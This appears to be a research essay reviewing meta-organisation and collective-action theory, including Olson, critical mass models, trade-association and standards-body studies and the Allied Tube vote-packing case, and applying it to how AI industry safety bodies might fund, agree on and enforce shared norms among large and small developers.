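Under the service logic, members deal with the association as buyers deal with a seller. The secretariat, the staff that runs the association for its members, is central because it supplies what they want. Selling services can also make the association less dependent on dues. But if it sells many elective goods, which are customised services that non-members can often buy too, members may come to see themselves mainly as customers and lose interest in their common purpose.

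Under the representation logic, members have the secretariat speak for them. They need to be similar enough for one organisation to represent them all, but many can remain passive, paying their dues and leaving the association to meet ministers. Because non-members also benefit from successful lobbying, associations often use selective goods, which only members receive, to persuade companies to join.

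Coordination requires much more of members, which have to adjust their conduct to reach a common goal. Garaudel gives self-regulation as a typical example. Passive support is no longer enough, because a safety norm achieves nothing if members vote for it and carry on as before. Coordination also tends to reduce the secretariat's authority, since the members do most of the work. In an extreme case, the body is little more than a place where company representatives meet.

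One body can follow several logics at once, and success in one may depend on another. Garaudel's example is collective bargaining, in which an employers' association negotiates with a trade union. The association represents its members during the talks, but the union has little reason to make concessions if those members can ignore the agreement. Similarly, if an AI association offered a government self-regulation in return for lighter laws, the government would have little reason to accept unless the association could make its members comply.

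Garaudel doesn't discuss AI bodies, but the scheme applies easily to them. The Frontier Model Forum mainly follows the coordination logic, because its members exchange information and work on common safety practices. Representation is a minor part of its work, although its director has testified to Congress.

The Agentic AI Foundation also coordinates through its shared protocols, but its members relate to it differently. The platinum companies, which set technical requirements, are partners. Gold members pay mainly for access and have little say, so they are closer to clients unless they are active in the working groups. The foundation can hardly represent all its members, because banks, chip companies, charities and a government agency have too little in common.

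### How a secretariat made a cooperative strong

Roux and Lecocq (2022), in *A Necessary Evil*, describe a secretariat that became powerful, although much of the theory treats the secretariat as weak. They studied a French cooperative of organic food retailers, which they call CORN, through 46 interviews and documents such as contracts and statutes. The members they interviewed represented 41 of the cooperative's more than 300 businesses.

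CORN began in 1986 as a federation for exchanging advice. It had no employees, and its members bought their supplies elsewhere. By the time of the study, the secretariat employed 700 people, and its members employed 2,500 in total. In 2002, when the federation became a cooperative, members bought 55 per cent of their supplies through it. That share later rose above 90 per cent.

Roux and Lecocq argue that the secretariat gained three kinds of control over the members. Technical control came from the expertise of the secretariat's specialists, who selected products, visited suppliers and checked where ingredients came from, while members gradually lost the knowledge to do this themselves. Committees of members still approved the purchasing criteria, but they relied on the specialists' advice.

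Bureaucratic control came from writing and enforcing rules. Members used to assess their own compliance. From 2012, an outside firm audited each member every other year. Members could prepare for these visits, so in 2014 the cooperative added surprise audits by the secretariat's staff. A member that bought too much elsewhere faced a financial penalty and, if it continued, expulsion. A committee chaired by members' representatives chose which shops to audit by surprise, but the secretariat's records influenced its choices.

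The secretariat had political control because it influenced the agenda. One member recalled a general assembly with 132 resolutions to approve. A sentence in them raised the share of supplies a member had to buy through CORN before it could stand for election from 60 to 75 per cent. Members voted on resolutions in bundles with little time for debate, so the secretariat could get changes through that might have failed on their own.

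A group of large members, big cooperatives in western France, resisted. They wanted better discounts and threatened to order from other wholesalers, and some suggested that they would leave. The board introduced a new discount scheme without a general vote. When members moved to cancel it, the board threatened to resign, and the scheme survived by a few votes. It gave the large members discounts, but smaller ones than they had wanted.

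Their threat was serious because CORN's warehouses needed a high volume of orders. One member recalled that one departing company had accounted for 7 per cent of the cooperative's turnover. CORN could absorb the loss because it was growing by 12 per cent a year. It later changed its statutes to make sudden departures harder.

The secretariat also made the membership more uniform. It encouraged its own employees to open shops and join as members, and sometimes helped finance the shops. These new members accepted stricter rules than the older ones. Support for the secretariat's powers grew as their number increased. Members complained about their loss of independence but considered it a "necessary evil", because supermarkets and investor-backed chains were moving into organic food.

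Roux and Lecocq define a strong meta-organisation as one that can sustain itself and achieve its purpose while keeping its members engaged. CORN meets that definition, but it is a single case, and they chose it partly because it differed from the usual examples. The French market for organic food was also growing very quickly. Rising sales may have paid for a larger secretariat and made its rules easier to accept, so it is hard to tell how much the secretariat contributed to CORN's success.

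Members obeyed CORN because they depended on it for the goods on their shelves. A large secretariat that only writes AI safety rules would not have the same power over its members. Roux and Lecocq cite research on international bodies whose large secretariats pass impressive resolutions that lead to little action. An AI body would need to supply something that developers could not easily replace, as the US nuclear industry does by linking insurance to membership of its operators' institute. The largest developers would be the hardest to make dependent because they have their own computing power and safety staff.

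### When associations do bind their members

The European Union is the clearest exception to the weakness that Ahrne and Brunsson describe. Its members are states, yet it can enforce many of its rules on them, and outsiders often adopt similar rules to do business with it. But unlike an association of companies, the Union can make law, so Berkowitz and colleagues treat it as an extreme case.

They also describe a case closer to the AI industry. Online advertising companies formed a body to write standards for adverts because people were installing ad blockers. The body left some enforcement to its members, including Google. Google's market position helped make the standard dominant, even among companies outside the body, but the arrangement also strengthened Google and raised antitrust concerns. A large member can give an association power that its secretariat lacks, but the association then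 depends on that member to apply the rules fairly, including to itself.

The researchers suggest that several other conditions help an association bind its members. At CORN, members needed what the association supplied, became more alike and faced a common competitor, and the secretariat had real powers. The cooperative's legal form also prevented it from absorbing its members, which made it safer for them to hand over some control. Berkowitz and colleagues add that companies may follow rules more readily when they joined voluntarily and see self-regulation as legitimate.

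None of this shows how much each condition matters. The theory rests largely on case studies, and Berkowitz and colleagues call for more comparisons, including between strong and weak bodies. At present, researchers can explain a weak association by its members' autonomy and a strong one by its secretariat, so the theory seems to fit almost any outcome. The variety of meta-organisations makes the problem worse. Berkowitz's *A Society of Meta-Organizations* gives examples that include the International Whaling Commission and committees that manage Catalan fisheries, and a finding about one may not hold for the other.

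The theory may also put too much weight on the members being organisations. *Critique on and development of meta organisation theory* argues that this is not the only thing that sets meta-organisations apart, and that the constitutional role of their members may matter even more. In an association, the members collectively hold final authority. A society of surgeons, whose members are people rather than organisations, might therefore also hesitate to discipline its most famous members.

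If that is right, the freedom to leave and control over the rules matter more than whether the members are companies. FINRA differs on both counts because US law requires most brokers to belong to it and a government agency supervises its rules. The body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch would have no government oversight, and any of the three could leave.

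## Does a mix of large and small members help or hinder collective action?

A very large member is hard to discipline, but it may pay for work that nobody else would fund. Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that free riding often prevents people or companies with a common interest from acting together to pursue it. Social scientists had mostly assumed that they would do so naturally.

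### Small groups and dominant members

Olson's *Collective Action* (2008), a short account of the theory in an economics dictionary, gives two conditions that can overcome this problem. The first is that the group offers selective goods to members that contribute, or punishes those that don't. The second is that the group is small.

Collective action is easier in small groups because each member keeps a large share of any benefit it produces for the group. Suppose a new safety test would cost $10 million to develop and would be worth $40 million to the industry. With two equal companies, each would gain $20 million, so either could profitably pay for the test alone. With ten, each would gain only $4 million, so none would pay alone. Two companies also notice what the other does, so they can bargain over how to split the cost. Members of a very large group can't bargain this way because nobody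 can tell whether any one member has contributed.

The same logic explains price fixing, since a few large firms can agree to keep prices high more easily than hundreds can. Being few would help Google, OpenAI and Anthropic fund a safety body, but it would also make it easier for them to collude, which is roughly what Cohere's Aidan Gomez fears.

Differences in size can offset the difficulty large groups have in acting together. If one of the ten companies received half of the benefit, it would pay for the test alone. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". The other members can then free ride. Olson called this the "exploitation of the great by the small" and saw signs of it in military alliances, international organisations and cartels.

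Even a privileged group may get too little of what it needs. Suppose a second test would also cost $10 million but be worth only $15 million to the industry. It would still be worth having, but the largest company would gain just $7.5 million from it, so no company would pay for it.

### How a few members can start something

Olson wrote only briefly about the advantages of having unequal members. The sociologists Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira developed the idea much further in *A Theory of the Critical Mass. I* (1985). They argue that collective action usually depends on a "critical mass", a small part of the group that contributes a lot while the majority does little or nothing. These contributors differ most from the average member, so the average member's interest is not enough to predict what a group will do.

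The main example is a neighbourhood of 1,000 homes whose school is due to close. The closure would reduce the value of each home by $20,000, and a legal case costing $100,000 would certainly prevent it. No ordinary homeowner would spend $100,000 to save $20,000. But a developer that owned 50 of the homes would lose $1 million if the school closed, so it could pay the whole bill and still be $900,000 better off.

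What happens after the first contribution depends on how much each further contribution adds to the result. With some goods, the first contributions achieve the most. In a well-off area, one phone call about a pothole might give a 40 per cent chance of a repair, a second call might raise it to 70 per cent and a third to only 80 per cent. With other goods, early contributions achieve little. In a poor area with little political influence, 20 calls might give a 1 per cent chance and 40 calls a 10 per cent chance, while 60 calls might worry city officials enough to raise it to 90 per cent.

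AI safety probably includes goods of both kinds. A shared database of attacks on models could be useful once two or three developers had contributed their best examples, and later contributions would mostly repeat them. A rule against releasing a model without an outside audit might achieve little until almost every frontier developer followed it, because customers could move to a developer that skipped the audit and released first.

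With a good like the database, the keenest members will probably contribute first and the others will free ride. This can waste some of the group's willingness to contribute, because less interested members would have contributed only early on, when each contribution achieves the most. In simulations by Oliver and colleagues, total contributions were as much as 20 to 30 per cent lower when the keenest members went first than when they went last. A large donor can reduce this problem by promising to match smaller gifts, so that the others have to give first.

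A good like the audit rule is hard to get started. A group of equal, small contributors will usually do nothing, since no early contribution achieves enough to be worth making. A few rich and highly interested members can make the early contributions themselves, after which joining becomes worthwhile for others.

A group without such members can use an all-or-none agreement, in which everyone promises a sum and gets it back if anyone fails to pay. Suppose a homeowner is considering giving $10,000 to a slow-starting campaign to save the school. Acting alone, the homeowner would need about $641,000 at stake to justify the gift. If the agreement commits the full $100,000, a stake above $10,000 is enough. An AI standards body could do the same by making a rule take effect only once every frontier developer had signed it.

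Critical mass theory does not fully explain where the critical mass comes from. Centola (2013) asks why anyone would join before many others have. According to the theory, large differences in resources create a few members that are both rich and highly motivated. The largest AI companies are rich, and they have a lot to lose if the public turns against AI. But a company with the resources to start collective action may still have a reason not to, for example if it expects an audit rule to delay its products.

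The theory also challenges Olson's claim that large groups act less. Oliver and Marwell (1988) argue in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* that larger groups will act less if a good becomes more expensive as more members share it. If its cost hardly changes, larger groups should act more, because they have more resources and are more likely to include a few keen, rich members. This advantage grows when members differ more.

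Writing a standard costs a standards body about the same for five companies as for 500, so a larger membership should make the writing easier to fund. But inspecting 500 companies costs far more than inspecting five.

### Five members and one standard

An example shows how unequal size can help with one task and hinder another. Suppose a body has five members, and a safety norm would be worth 100 to them in total. They get this benefit only if somebody writes a standard, which costs 30, and all five comply with it, which costs each of them 12. The total cost is 90, so the norm has a net benefit of 10.

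Suppose first that one large member would receive a benefit of 60 and four small members would receive 10 each. If everyone complied, the large member could pay the 42 needed for the writing and its own compliance and still have 18 left. But each small member would spend 12 to gain 10, so none will comply unless the large member covers at least 2 of each one's cost. Covering that for all four costs the large member 8 and leaves it with 10.

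Now suppose each member would receive 20. Nobody will write the standard alone, because writing and complying with it would cost 42. But once the standard exists, each member gains 8 by complying, as long as the other four do too. If they split the cost of writing equally, each pays 6 and has a net gain of 2.

One large member therefore makes the standard easier to fund but leaves the small members with too little reason to comply. If the members are less unequal, they can fund the standard and the small ones can still have enough reason to comply, as the middle row of the table shows.

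| Benefits | Will one member pay for the writing alone? | Will the others comply without help? | What the group still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 10, 10, 10, 10 | Yes, it has 18 left | No, each loses 2 | Payments of at least 2 to each small member |
| 48, 13, 13, 13, 13 | Yes, it has 6 left | Yes, each gains 1 | Nothing |
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | No, it would lose 22 | Yes, each gains 8 | An agreement to share the cost of writing |

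The group needs no special arrangement if the large member's benefit is between 42 and 52 and the small members share the rest equally. Below 42, the large member's benefit does not cover its costs of writing the standard and complying with it. Above 52, each small member's benefit is less than its compliance cost of 12.

The average benefit is 20 in every row. That is too little for one member to be willing to pay for writing the standard, but more than enough for a member to be willing to comply. Inequality helps get the standard written because it raises one member's benefit far above the average, but it can hurt compliance because it pushes the other members' benefits below the average.

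Simulations of much larger groups have produced a similar pattern. Oliver's 1993 review of mathematical models of collective action describes a study that simulated 2,794 cases in which an organiser tried to recruit contributors. Greater differences among members made success more likely when the average level of interest or resources would have led to failure, and less likely when the average would have led to success.

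### What the example assumes

The most important assumption is that a single breach destroys the whole benefit. Equal members are willing to comply because a member that cheats loses its own share too. Their situation is close to what *The Dynamics and Dilemmas of Collective Action* (Heckathorn, 1996) calls an assurance game, in which each player will cooperate if it is sure that the others will, so they mainly need to trust one another.

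Many safety norms work differently, because four careful companies are usually better than none. Suppose each company that complies adds 20 to the total benefit. A member of the equal group would save 12 by cheating and lose only 4, so every member would be tempted to free ride. The group with one large member would do no better. Each small member would gain only 2 from its own compliance, so the large member would have to pay each of them 10 to comply, which it could not afford after paying to write the standard.

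The example also assumes that everyone knows everyone else's costs and benefits. In practice, a small member could exaggerate its costs to get a larger payment. The large member would pay each small member up to 4.5 rather than lose the norm, so small members could exaggerate by a lot.

In the example, every member faces the same compliance cost. In practice, a large developer would probably spend more in total because it has more models to test, but compliance could take up a much larger share of a start-up's budget.

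Finally, the example leaves out competition. If a costly norm would drive small rivals out of business, a large member might prefer not to help them comply, and might even support a stricter norm than safety requires.

### Why enforcement changes the effect of a mixed membership

Members of a real body can also put pressure on one another. In *Collective Action and Group Heterogeneity*, Heckathorn (1993) models three systems. In a voluntary system, members decide freely whether to contribute. In a compliance system, they can create norms and enforce them on one another. In a balanced system, they can create and enforce norms or organise against them.

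*Whatever Happened to Critical Mass Theory?* (Oliver and Marwell, 2001) summarises the results. When the average member has little interest in the collective good, greater differences in interest increase cooperation in all three systems. When average interest is higher, greater differences still increase voluntary cooperation, but they reduce cooperation in the compliance system and reduce it drastically in the balanced system.

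A likely reason is that almost all members of a uniform group that wants a rule will help enforce it, whereas a mixed group includes members that would lose more from the rule than they gain. Those members can quietly stay out of a voluntary system, but enforcement gives them a reason to fight back, and a balanced system lets them do so.

This suggests that a mixed membership may do little harm to an AI body until the body starts to enforce its norms. While audits are optional, one enthusiastic large developer can pay for the first ones, and small developers can ignore them. If the body then makes audits compulsory, small developers that cannot afford them have a reason to organise against the rule.

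Heckathorn's models also produce what he calls "hypocritical compliance", in which members press others to obey a rule while breaking it themselves. A frontier developer could, for instance, support strict audits for its rivals while delaying its own. In the models, this behaviour often helps cooperation develop, because the pressure eventually becomes strong enough to make everyone comply. Full compliance would be less likely in a body where nobody dared to press the largest member.

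### Evidence from trade associations

Michael Barnett's *One Voice, but Whose Voice?* (2013) examined whose interests trade associations serve by comparing the activity of 148 major associations over time with the profitability of their industries and of the dominant firms within them. Association spending rose when the profitability of an industry's four largest firms fell, but was unrelated to the profitability of the industry overall. Lawton, Rajwani and Minto (2018), in *Why Trade Associations Matter*, cite the study as evidence that the largest firms' interests are the main influence on what associations do.

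This partly supports Olson, who expected the members with the most at stake to get an association to act. But it raises doubts about whether small members exploit large ones. Small members may pay very little, but they can free-ride only if the association pursues goals they share. If the four largest companies use an association to fight a rule that affects only those four, the other members gain nothing.

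Barnett's finding is a correlation, and it concerns spending. It does not show whether the associations' members agreed on common rules or followed them.

Research on lobbying gives mixed support to Olson's claim that concentrated industries, in which a few firms make most of the sales, organise more easily. *New Evidence for the Theory of Groups* (Drope and Hansen, 2009) studied trade associations that lobby in Washington and found that those in concentrated industries were more likely to be politically active. *Competition and Political Organization* (Bombardini and Trebbi) used data on lobbying expenditures across US industries and found that firms in concentrated industries did more of their lobbying individually, while those in more competitive industries did more of it through an association.

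These findings can both be true, because a large firm can afford to support an active association and still do most of its lobbying alone. Bombardini and Trebbi suggest that a firm with a distinctive product gains from protection designed for that product. Similarly, a large AI developer might put more effort into getting rules that suit its own models than into a common position.

Lobbying is an imperfect guide to safety norms, though. A company can support a lobbying campaign by giving money, but a safety norm may require it to delay a product. Concentrated industries that lobby effectively could therefore still regulate themselves poorly.

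### Evidence from experiments

Laboratory experiments can test the effect of group composition more directly. In a typical public goods experiment, each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a common fund. The experimenter increases the fund and divides it among all the players, including those who contributed nothing.

Many of the players in Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames's early experiments on free riding were high school students. Oliver's review reports that average free riding was about 50 per cent, and was higher when players thought they were in larger groups. This supports Olson's claim that larger groups free ride more, but his theory also predicts that self-interested players would contribute almost nothing. Only a group of economics graduate students behaved as he predicted. Companies that answer to shareholders may behave more like the economics students than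 the high school students.

Reuben and Riedl (2009), in *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups*, compared Olson's privileged groups with normal ones, both with and without an option for players to pay to punish one another. In a normal group, each player gets back less than a dollar for every dollar they put into a shared fund, so they lose money by contributing. A privileged group has a member who gets back more than a dollar and would profit from contributing even if nobody else did.

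As Olson's theory predicts, privileged groups contributed more than normal groups when players could not punish one another, but still much less than would have been best for the group. Once players could punish one another, privileged groups contributed no more than normal groups. Members of privileged groups aimed less of their punishment at the worst free riders, and inequality within these groups increased.

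The experiment supports the idea that a dominant member helps with funding but not with enforcement. It also fits Heckathorn's prediction that differences among members do more harm once a group can punish.

The kind of inequality also matters. In laboratory groups whose members valued the public good unequally, players cooperated less and were worse at using punishment to sustain cooperation. But when members differed in their ability to provide the good, contributions were higher and more stable. An AI standards body might therefore cope well if one company has more computing power and expertise to share. It would have more trouble if one company gained far more from the norm than the others, as the large member does in the five-member example.

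These experiments involve small sums and players with no staff, customers or products. The players also punish one another individually, whereas a standards body would usually act through a committee. The results are more useful for understanding how inequality affects cooperation than for predicting how much Google would contribute.

### Helping small members to comply

An association can respond to unequal size by charging its larger members more, which is already common. In *Who Governs the Business Association?*, Egerod, Libgober and Thieme (2026) found that 87 per cent of the 1,013 US business associations for which they had data charge some members higher dues than others. In the typical association, the highest dues were almost four times the lowest.

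Weighted dues help to fund a standard, but they may not be enough to secure compliance. Suppose the five members split the cost of writing the standard in proportion to their benefits, so that the large member pays 18 and each small member pays 3. Each small member would then lose 5 by joining in, and would still lose 2 by complying even if it paid no dues.

The large member could subsidize small members to help them comply, either with money or with free testing tools, shared auditors or specialist staff on loan. Paying after a member has complied would be safer, since a member that received the money first could keep it and ignore the norm. Testing tools avoid some of this risk because they are useful only to a company that tests its models.

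A body could also set graded duties, requiring less of some members than of others. If a simpler procedure reduced each small member's compliance cost from 12 to 9, each would gain 1 by complying and would need no subsidy. But a lighter duty may make the norm less effective. If the total benefit fell below 90, each small member's tenth of it would be worth less than 9, and small members would again refuse to comply.

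Basing duties on company size has a more serious problem in AI, because a developer with few employees could still build a dangerous model. A standards body could instead base duties on what a model can do and how many people use it. Some small companies would then face the full duties and would need a subsidy.

### Whether paying more brings more control

All of these remedies could give large members more control. A company that pays half of a body's dues can threaten to leave, and one that pays subsidies can decide which small members get help and on what terms. Whoever sets the thresholds for graded duties decides which rivals face the full cost of compliance.

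Egerod and colleagues obtained the governing documents of 112 associations, though these associations may not be typical. Only about 10 per cent gave their main members votes in proportion to their investment or resources, while 46 per cent gave each member one vote. An association can therefore charge some members higher dues without giving them proportionally more votes.

Large firms can still fill an association's board when members have equal votes. Among publicly traded companies, those with a seat on an association's board had about 16 times the assets of those without one. They were more than eight times as large as other companies in the same industry.

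Egerod and colleagues also found that an association became more likely to lobby after a company that lobbies joined its board, mainly when the company was large for its industry. Large companies had more effect on associations whose boards changed slowly. In the main analysis, unequal dues did not increase a new board member's effect. With a different method of matching the records, however, large companies had more influence where dues were more unequal. So dues may buy some control, but the evidence is stronger for the influence of boards with long-standing members.

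Large members can also decide to exclude small ones. In December 2017, the board of the Financial Services Roundtable, a US industry association, limited membership to banks with at least $25 billion in assets, plus Visa and Mastercard. Thirty-seven firms had to leave, including the insurer State Farm, whose chief executive was due to become the association's chairman. Some members had complained that the Roundtable had lost focus by admitting more varied firms. Lawton and colleagues describe a broader tendency for associations with wide interests to become narrower or give way to more specialised ones, because varied members are hard to coordinate.

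Small members have some bargaining power because an association that wants to speak for a whole industry needs them, and they are harder to recruit if they have little say. But that need could also lead a body to recruit small members mainly for show. *Business Collective Action* (Buchanan, 2025) distinguishes "representative" from "controlled" collective action by whose interests it serves. An AI body whose small members all depended on grants from one frontier developer could appear representative while being controlled.

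A body could limit this control by fixing the subsidy formula in its rules, requiring large members to commit funds for several years, and having independent trustees distribute the money. Large members could not then reward allies or cut off critics, but they could still refuse to renew their commitment when it expired.

The size of the subsidy also affects who has a reason to defend the norm. If the large member in the example pays each small member the minimum of 2, it keeps the entire gain of 10 and the small members only break even. They would lose nothing if the norm collapsed, so they have little reason to defend it. If the large member pays each of them 4, all five members end up 2 ahead, as they would in the equal group. The small members would then have a reason to defend the norm, but the large member would have much less to lose by abandoning it.

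## How does membership shape what a standard says and how fast it is written?

Members must agree on a safety norm before they can comply with it. Most standards bodies decide by consensus, which requires broad support and no sustained opposition from any important group. In 1991 the International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes standards for electrical equipment, reported that its standards took an average of 87 months to develop. Farrell and Simcoe (2009), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, cite that figure and attribute such delays to each side holding out for its own version until the other gives up.

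### How the waiting contest works

Suppose two AI developers have each built a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and a standards body has to choose one. Both companies would prefer either test to no standard, but the loser has to rebuild its testing around a competitor's software while the winner keeps using its own. Each company knows how good its own test is, but not the other's. They cannot merge the tests or pay each other to give way.

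Under these conditions, the model works in four steps:

1. Each company chooses how long to hold out. Conceding ends the delay but leaves the company with the loser's smaller payoff.
2. A company with a better test holds out for longer, because winning is worth more to it.
3. The company with the worse test therefore concedes first, and the body adopts the better test.
4. The more the winner gains compared with the loser, the longer both hold out. If they would gain equally, neither has a reason to wait.

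For example, suppose that test scores range from 0 to 1, all equally likely, and that the companies value a benefit about 10 per cent less for each year they wait for it. A company whose test has a score of q then concedes after −(v/r) ln(1 − q²) years. Here r is the discount rate of 0.1, and v, the vested interest, is the winner's extra payoff divided by the loser's payoff. The table shows what happens when the worse test has a score of 0.5.

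| Winner's payoff compared with the loser's | Time until the company with the worse test concedes | Best time for a neutral member to step in |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 17 months | 17 months |
| 2 times | 35 months | 14 months |
| 3 times | 69 months | 10 months |

Doubling the vested interest doubles the delay. The delay is also longer when both proposals are good, even though the choice between them then matters least. For example, if the winner gets twice as much as the loser and the worse test scores 0.8 out of 1, its owner holds out for about ten years, although the other test can be at most 0.2 better.

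The last column assumes that the body has a neutral member who doesn't know which test is better but can end the contest by picking one at random. This member should wait a while first, because a company with a very poor test will concede early. After that, the information gained by waiting longer isn't worth the delay. In the second row, the neutral member would save the body about 20 months but would pick the worse test half the time.

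Farrell and Simcoe note that many standards bodies encourage neutral parties to take part and let a large majority approve a standard. A few academics or customers could therefore break a deadlock between companies, so mixed membership can sometimes speed up agreement.

Differences in size can also speed up standard-setting. If everyone expects one company to set the standard, as computer makers may once have expected of IBM, the others may concede at once. Small companies are often keener than large ones to have a standard, so a large company may hold out until they concede, even if its proposal is worse. A body with one very large member might quickly agree on a standard that suits that member. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are more evenly matched, and could take longer to agree if each wanted its own testing method to become the standard.

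The model fits some safety norms badly because it assumes that both sides prefer any standard to none. A developer that expects an audit rule to delay its products gains from every month without the rule, so it may never concede. The model also leaves out compromise. Many standards include options for particular companies' products, which makes agreement easier but leaves more undecided.

### Companies and delay at the Internet Engineering Task Force

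In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2010) tested whether private stakes slow agreement, using records from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the standards the internet runs on. The task force's early members were mostly academic and government researchers, but companies sent more people as the internet became commercial. The private sector's share of participants rose from about half in 1993 to more than 80 per cent in 2001.

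The data cover 3,521 proposals that the Task Force's committees received between 1993 and 2003. Simcoe analysed the 2,601 that were revised at least once, although the main estimate excludes those that expired without publication. For each proposal, Simcoe calculated the committee's "suit-to-beard" ratio, the percentage of email domains on its mailing list that belonged to commercial organisations.

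A committee might be slow because its technology is difficult, so Simcoe compared standards with documents that the Task Force publishes without endorsing them as standards. These documents go through the same review, often in the same committee, but companies have less reason to fight over them. If difficult technology were the whole explanation, both kinds of document should slow down together.

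Each one-percentage-point increase in the commercial share added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, compared with the unendorsed documents. Private participation in the committees grew by 30 points during the 1990s, which implies a delay of about eight months, a large one for a process that took 774 days on average.

The size of the effect depends on the method. The estimate fell to 5.4 days per point when Simcoe compared only proposals within the same committee, and rose to 12.3 days when the analysis allowed for the possibility that controversial proposals had switched from one kind of document to the other. These figures imply a delay of between five months and a year for a 30-point difference.

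As companies came to dominate the committees, the members became more alike in type of organisation, but the committees became slower because the companies had competing products to protect. The slowdown was largest for standards close to new applications, such as instant messaging, where Microsoft and AOL had rival systems. So a body that admits only AI developers may still find it hard to agree on a norm that would favour one developer's methods.

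Standards also took longer, by three to six months, when their authors included people from universities or non-profit organisations. Simcoe suggests that these groups had less to offer in return for support, since a company can license a patent cheaply or give way in another committee, while a university usually can't. This result is less certain than the main one because it was not statistically significant in the comparison within committees. But it suggests that a charity with strong views may struggle to win support for them on an AI standards body, because it may have nothing to trade.

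The study measures speed and not the quality of the standards. Some delay is worthwhile, because engineers improve their proposals while they argue.

### Settling the text before the meeting

Companies can also negotiate a proposal elsewhere before a formal committee sees it. Leiponen (2005), in *Clubs and Standards*, studied the Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), founded in 1998 to develop specifications for a new generation of mobile phone networks. Some of its members were also forming and joining dozens of outside industry associations, or "clubs", where they could build support for a proposal and settle the main trade-offs before presenting it to 3GPP.

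This probably made 3GPP faster. But a small company outside the club might not see a specification until it was nearly finished, and would then struggle to persuade anyone to reopen it.

Leiponen found that companies with more ties to other members through consortia had more influence in 3GPP, even after accounting for their size, patents and private alliances. This analysis could not show which came first, since influential companies might have received more invitations. *Competing Through Cooperation* (Leiponen, 2008) followed companies over time and used two events that changed their connections, a merger of consortia and the entry of Asian firms. It found that taking part in consortia led companies to contribute more to new specifications, and that the contacts they made there helped them change specifications already under way.

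Most 3GPP members were not trying to shape the specifications. Leiponen thinks they probably joined to learn about new technology from the leading companies. A standards body can therefore have many members but only a few that write its standards. Bar and Leiponen (2014) add that companies contribute to standards partly to improve their position in the network, so those few may become better connected with each standard they help to write.

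Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have the same opportunity, because they belong to both narrow and broad AI bodies. They could settle a testing method among six companies in the Frontier Model Forum and then present it to a much larger group. Leiponen advised policymakers to keep consortia open to the whole industry and make sure that small companies can afford the fees.

Leiponen describes a 1990 study by Weiss and Sirbu, who found that committees were more likely to choose a technology if larger firms backed it and if its backers submitted more technical contributions. Technical superiority made no significant difference. This casts some doubt on the waiting contest, in which the better proposal wins, though Weiss and Sirbu examined only eleven decisions.

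### Taking a proposal to a friendlier body

A company that dislikes the demands of one standards body may be able to take its proposal to another, which economists call forum shopping. *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) assumes that bodies differ in how much they favour a proposal's sponsor over the people who will use the standard. Membership is not part of the model, but it probably affects which side a body favours. A body of AI developers is likely to be more sympathetic to a developer than a body that includes hospitals and insurers would be.

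A sponsor may do better with a stricter standards body, because users may not trust approval from the friendliest one. Suppose customers think a proposed standard's value to them is equally likely to be anywhere from −12 to 8. The average is −2, so they won't adopt it without assurance. If a body approves only proposals worth at least −8, the average approved proposal is worth 0, which is just enough to persuade customers to adopt it. The sponsor then has an 80 per cent chance of approval.

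If the range is instead −14 to 6, the proposal looks weaker from the start. The sponsor then needs a stricter body that rejects anything worth less than −6, and the proposal's chance of approval falls to 60 per cent. Lerner and Tirole similarly conclude that sponsors of attractive proposals choose friendlier bodies and make fewer concessions to users.

*The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2005) tested the theory on nearly 60 bodies. The more sponsor-friendly bodies required fewer concessions from sponsors, for example on patent licensing terms. This pattern was stronger in fields where sponsors had more bodies to choose from. These are correlations, but we would expect them if sponsors compare bodies before choosing one.

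Forum shopping limits how strict a voluntary AI standards body can be, because developers can use a more lenient body or found a new one if it requires more than customers insist on. Customers are also a weaker check on safety than on ordinary quality, because many of the people a dangerous model could harm never bought it. A bank, for example, might be satisfied with a standard that does not cover biological weapons.

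Being able to choose among standards bodies can reduce delay, since companies with rival technologies may join different bodies instead of fighting in the same one. The industry then ends up with competing standards. The Internet Engineering Task Force had few competitors, which is one reason companies argued there for so long.

### How steel companies packed a vote

Companies that can't find a friendlier body can try to change the membership of the one they have. The best-known example is *Allied Tube v. Indian Head*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1988. The case (opinion reproduced on FindLaw) concerns the National Fire Protection Association, a private body with more than 31,500 members from industry, labour, universities, insurance, medicine, fire services and government.

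The association publishes the National Electrical Code, a set of rules for wiring buildings. Twenty-five states and the District of Columbia adopted the code word for word, and 19 other states adopted it with minor changes. Many insurers would not cover a building that did not comply with it. The code allowed builders to run wires through steel tubes, known as conduit. In 1980 a manufacturer proposed allowing plastic conduit too. Plastic was cheaper to install, but there was some scientific concern that it might give off toxic fumes in a fire.

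One of the association's expert panels approved the proposal, which then needed only a simple majority of the members at the 1980 annual meeting. Allied Tube, the largest US producer of steel conduit, agreed with other steel interests to fill the meeting with new members who would vote against it. They recruited 230 people, 155 of them through Allied, including the wife of a sales director. They spent more than $100,000 on membership fees, registration and attendance. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how and when to vote.

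The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted, the other members had supported plastic by 390 to 164, and the steel group overturned a majority of about 70 per cent at a cost of less than $500 per recruit.

The plastic manufacturer appealed to the association's board, which decided that the steel group had circumvented the rules but not broken them. The manufacturer then sued under antitrust law. A jury found that Allied had genuinely believed, at least in part, that plastic was unsafe, but that it had subverted the process and unreasonably restrained trade. The jury awarded $3.8 million in damages, which the law triples to $11.4 million.

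Allied argued that it was immune because its real aim was to influence the state governments that adopt the code, and antitrust law generally protects lobbying. The Supreme Court rejected this by seven votes to two, holding that a company with an economic interest has no such immunity when it exercises decision-making power in a private body made up of market participants. The Court ruled only on immunity, not on what antitrust law requires of standards bodies in general. But it said that obeying a body's own rules is not enough if those rules fail to prevent interested members from biasing the outcome.

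### Rules against packing

Many standards bodies now limit how much one group can achieve by outnumbering the others. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits standards developers in the United States, has a balance rule. Farrell and Simcoe quote the 2006 version, which bars any single interest category from forming a majority of the decision-making group. The categories include producers, users, consumers and people with a general interest, such as academics.

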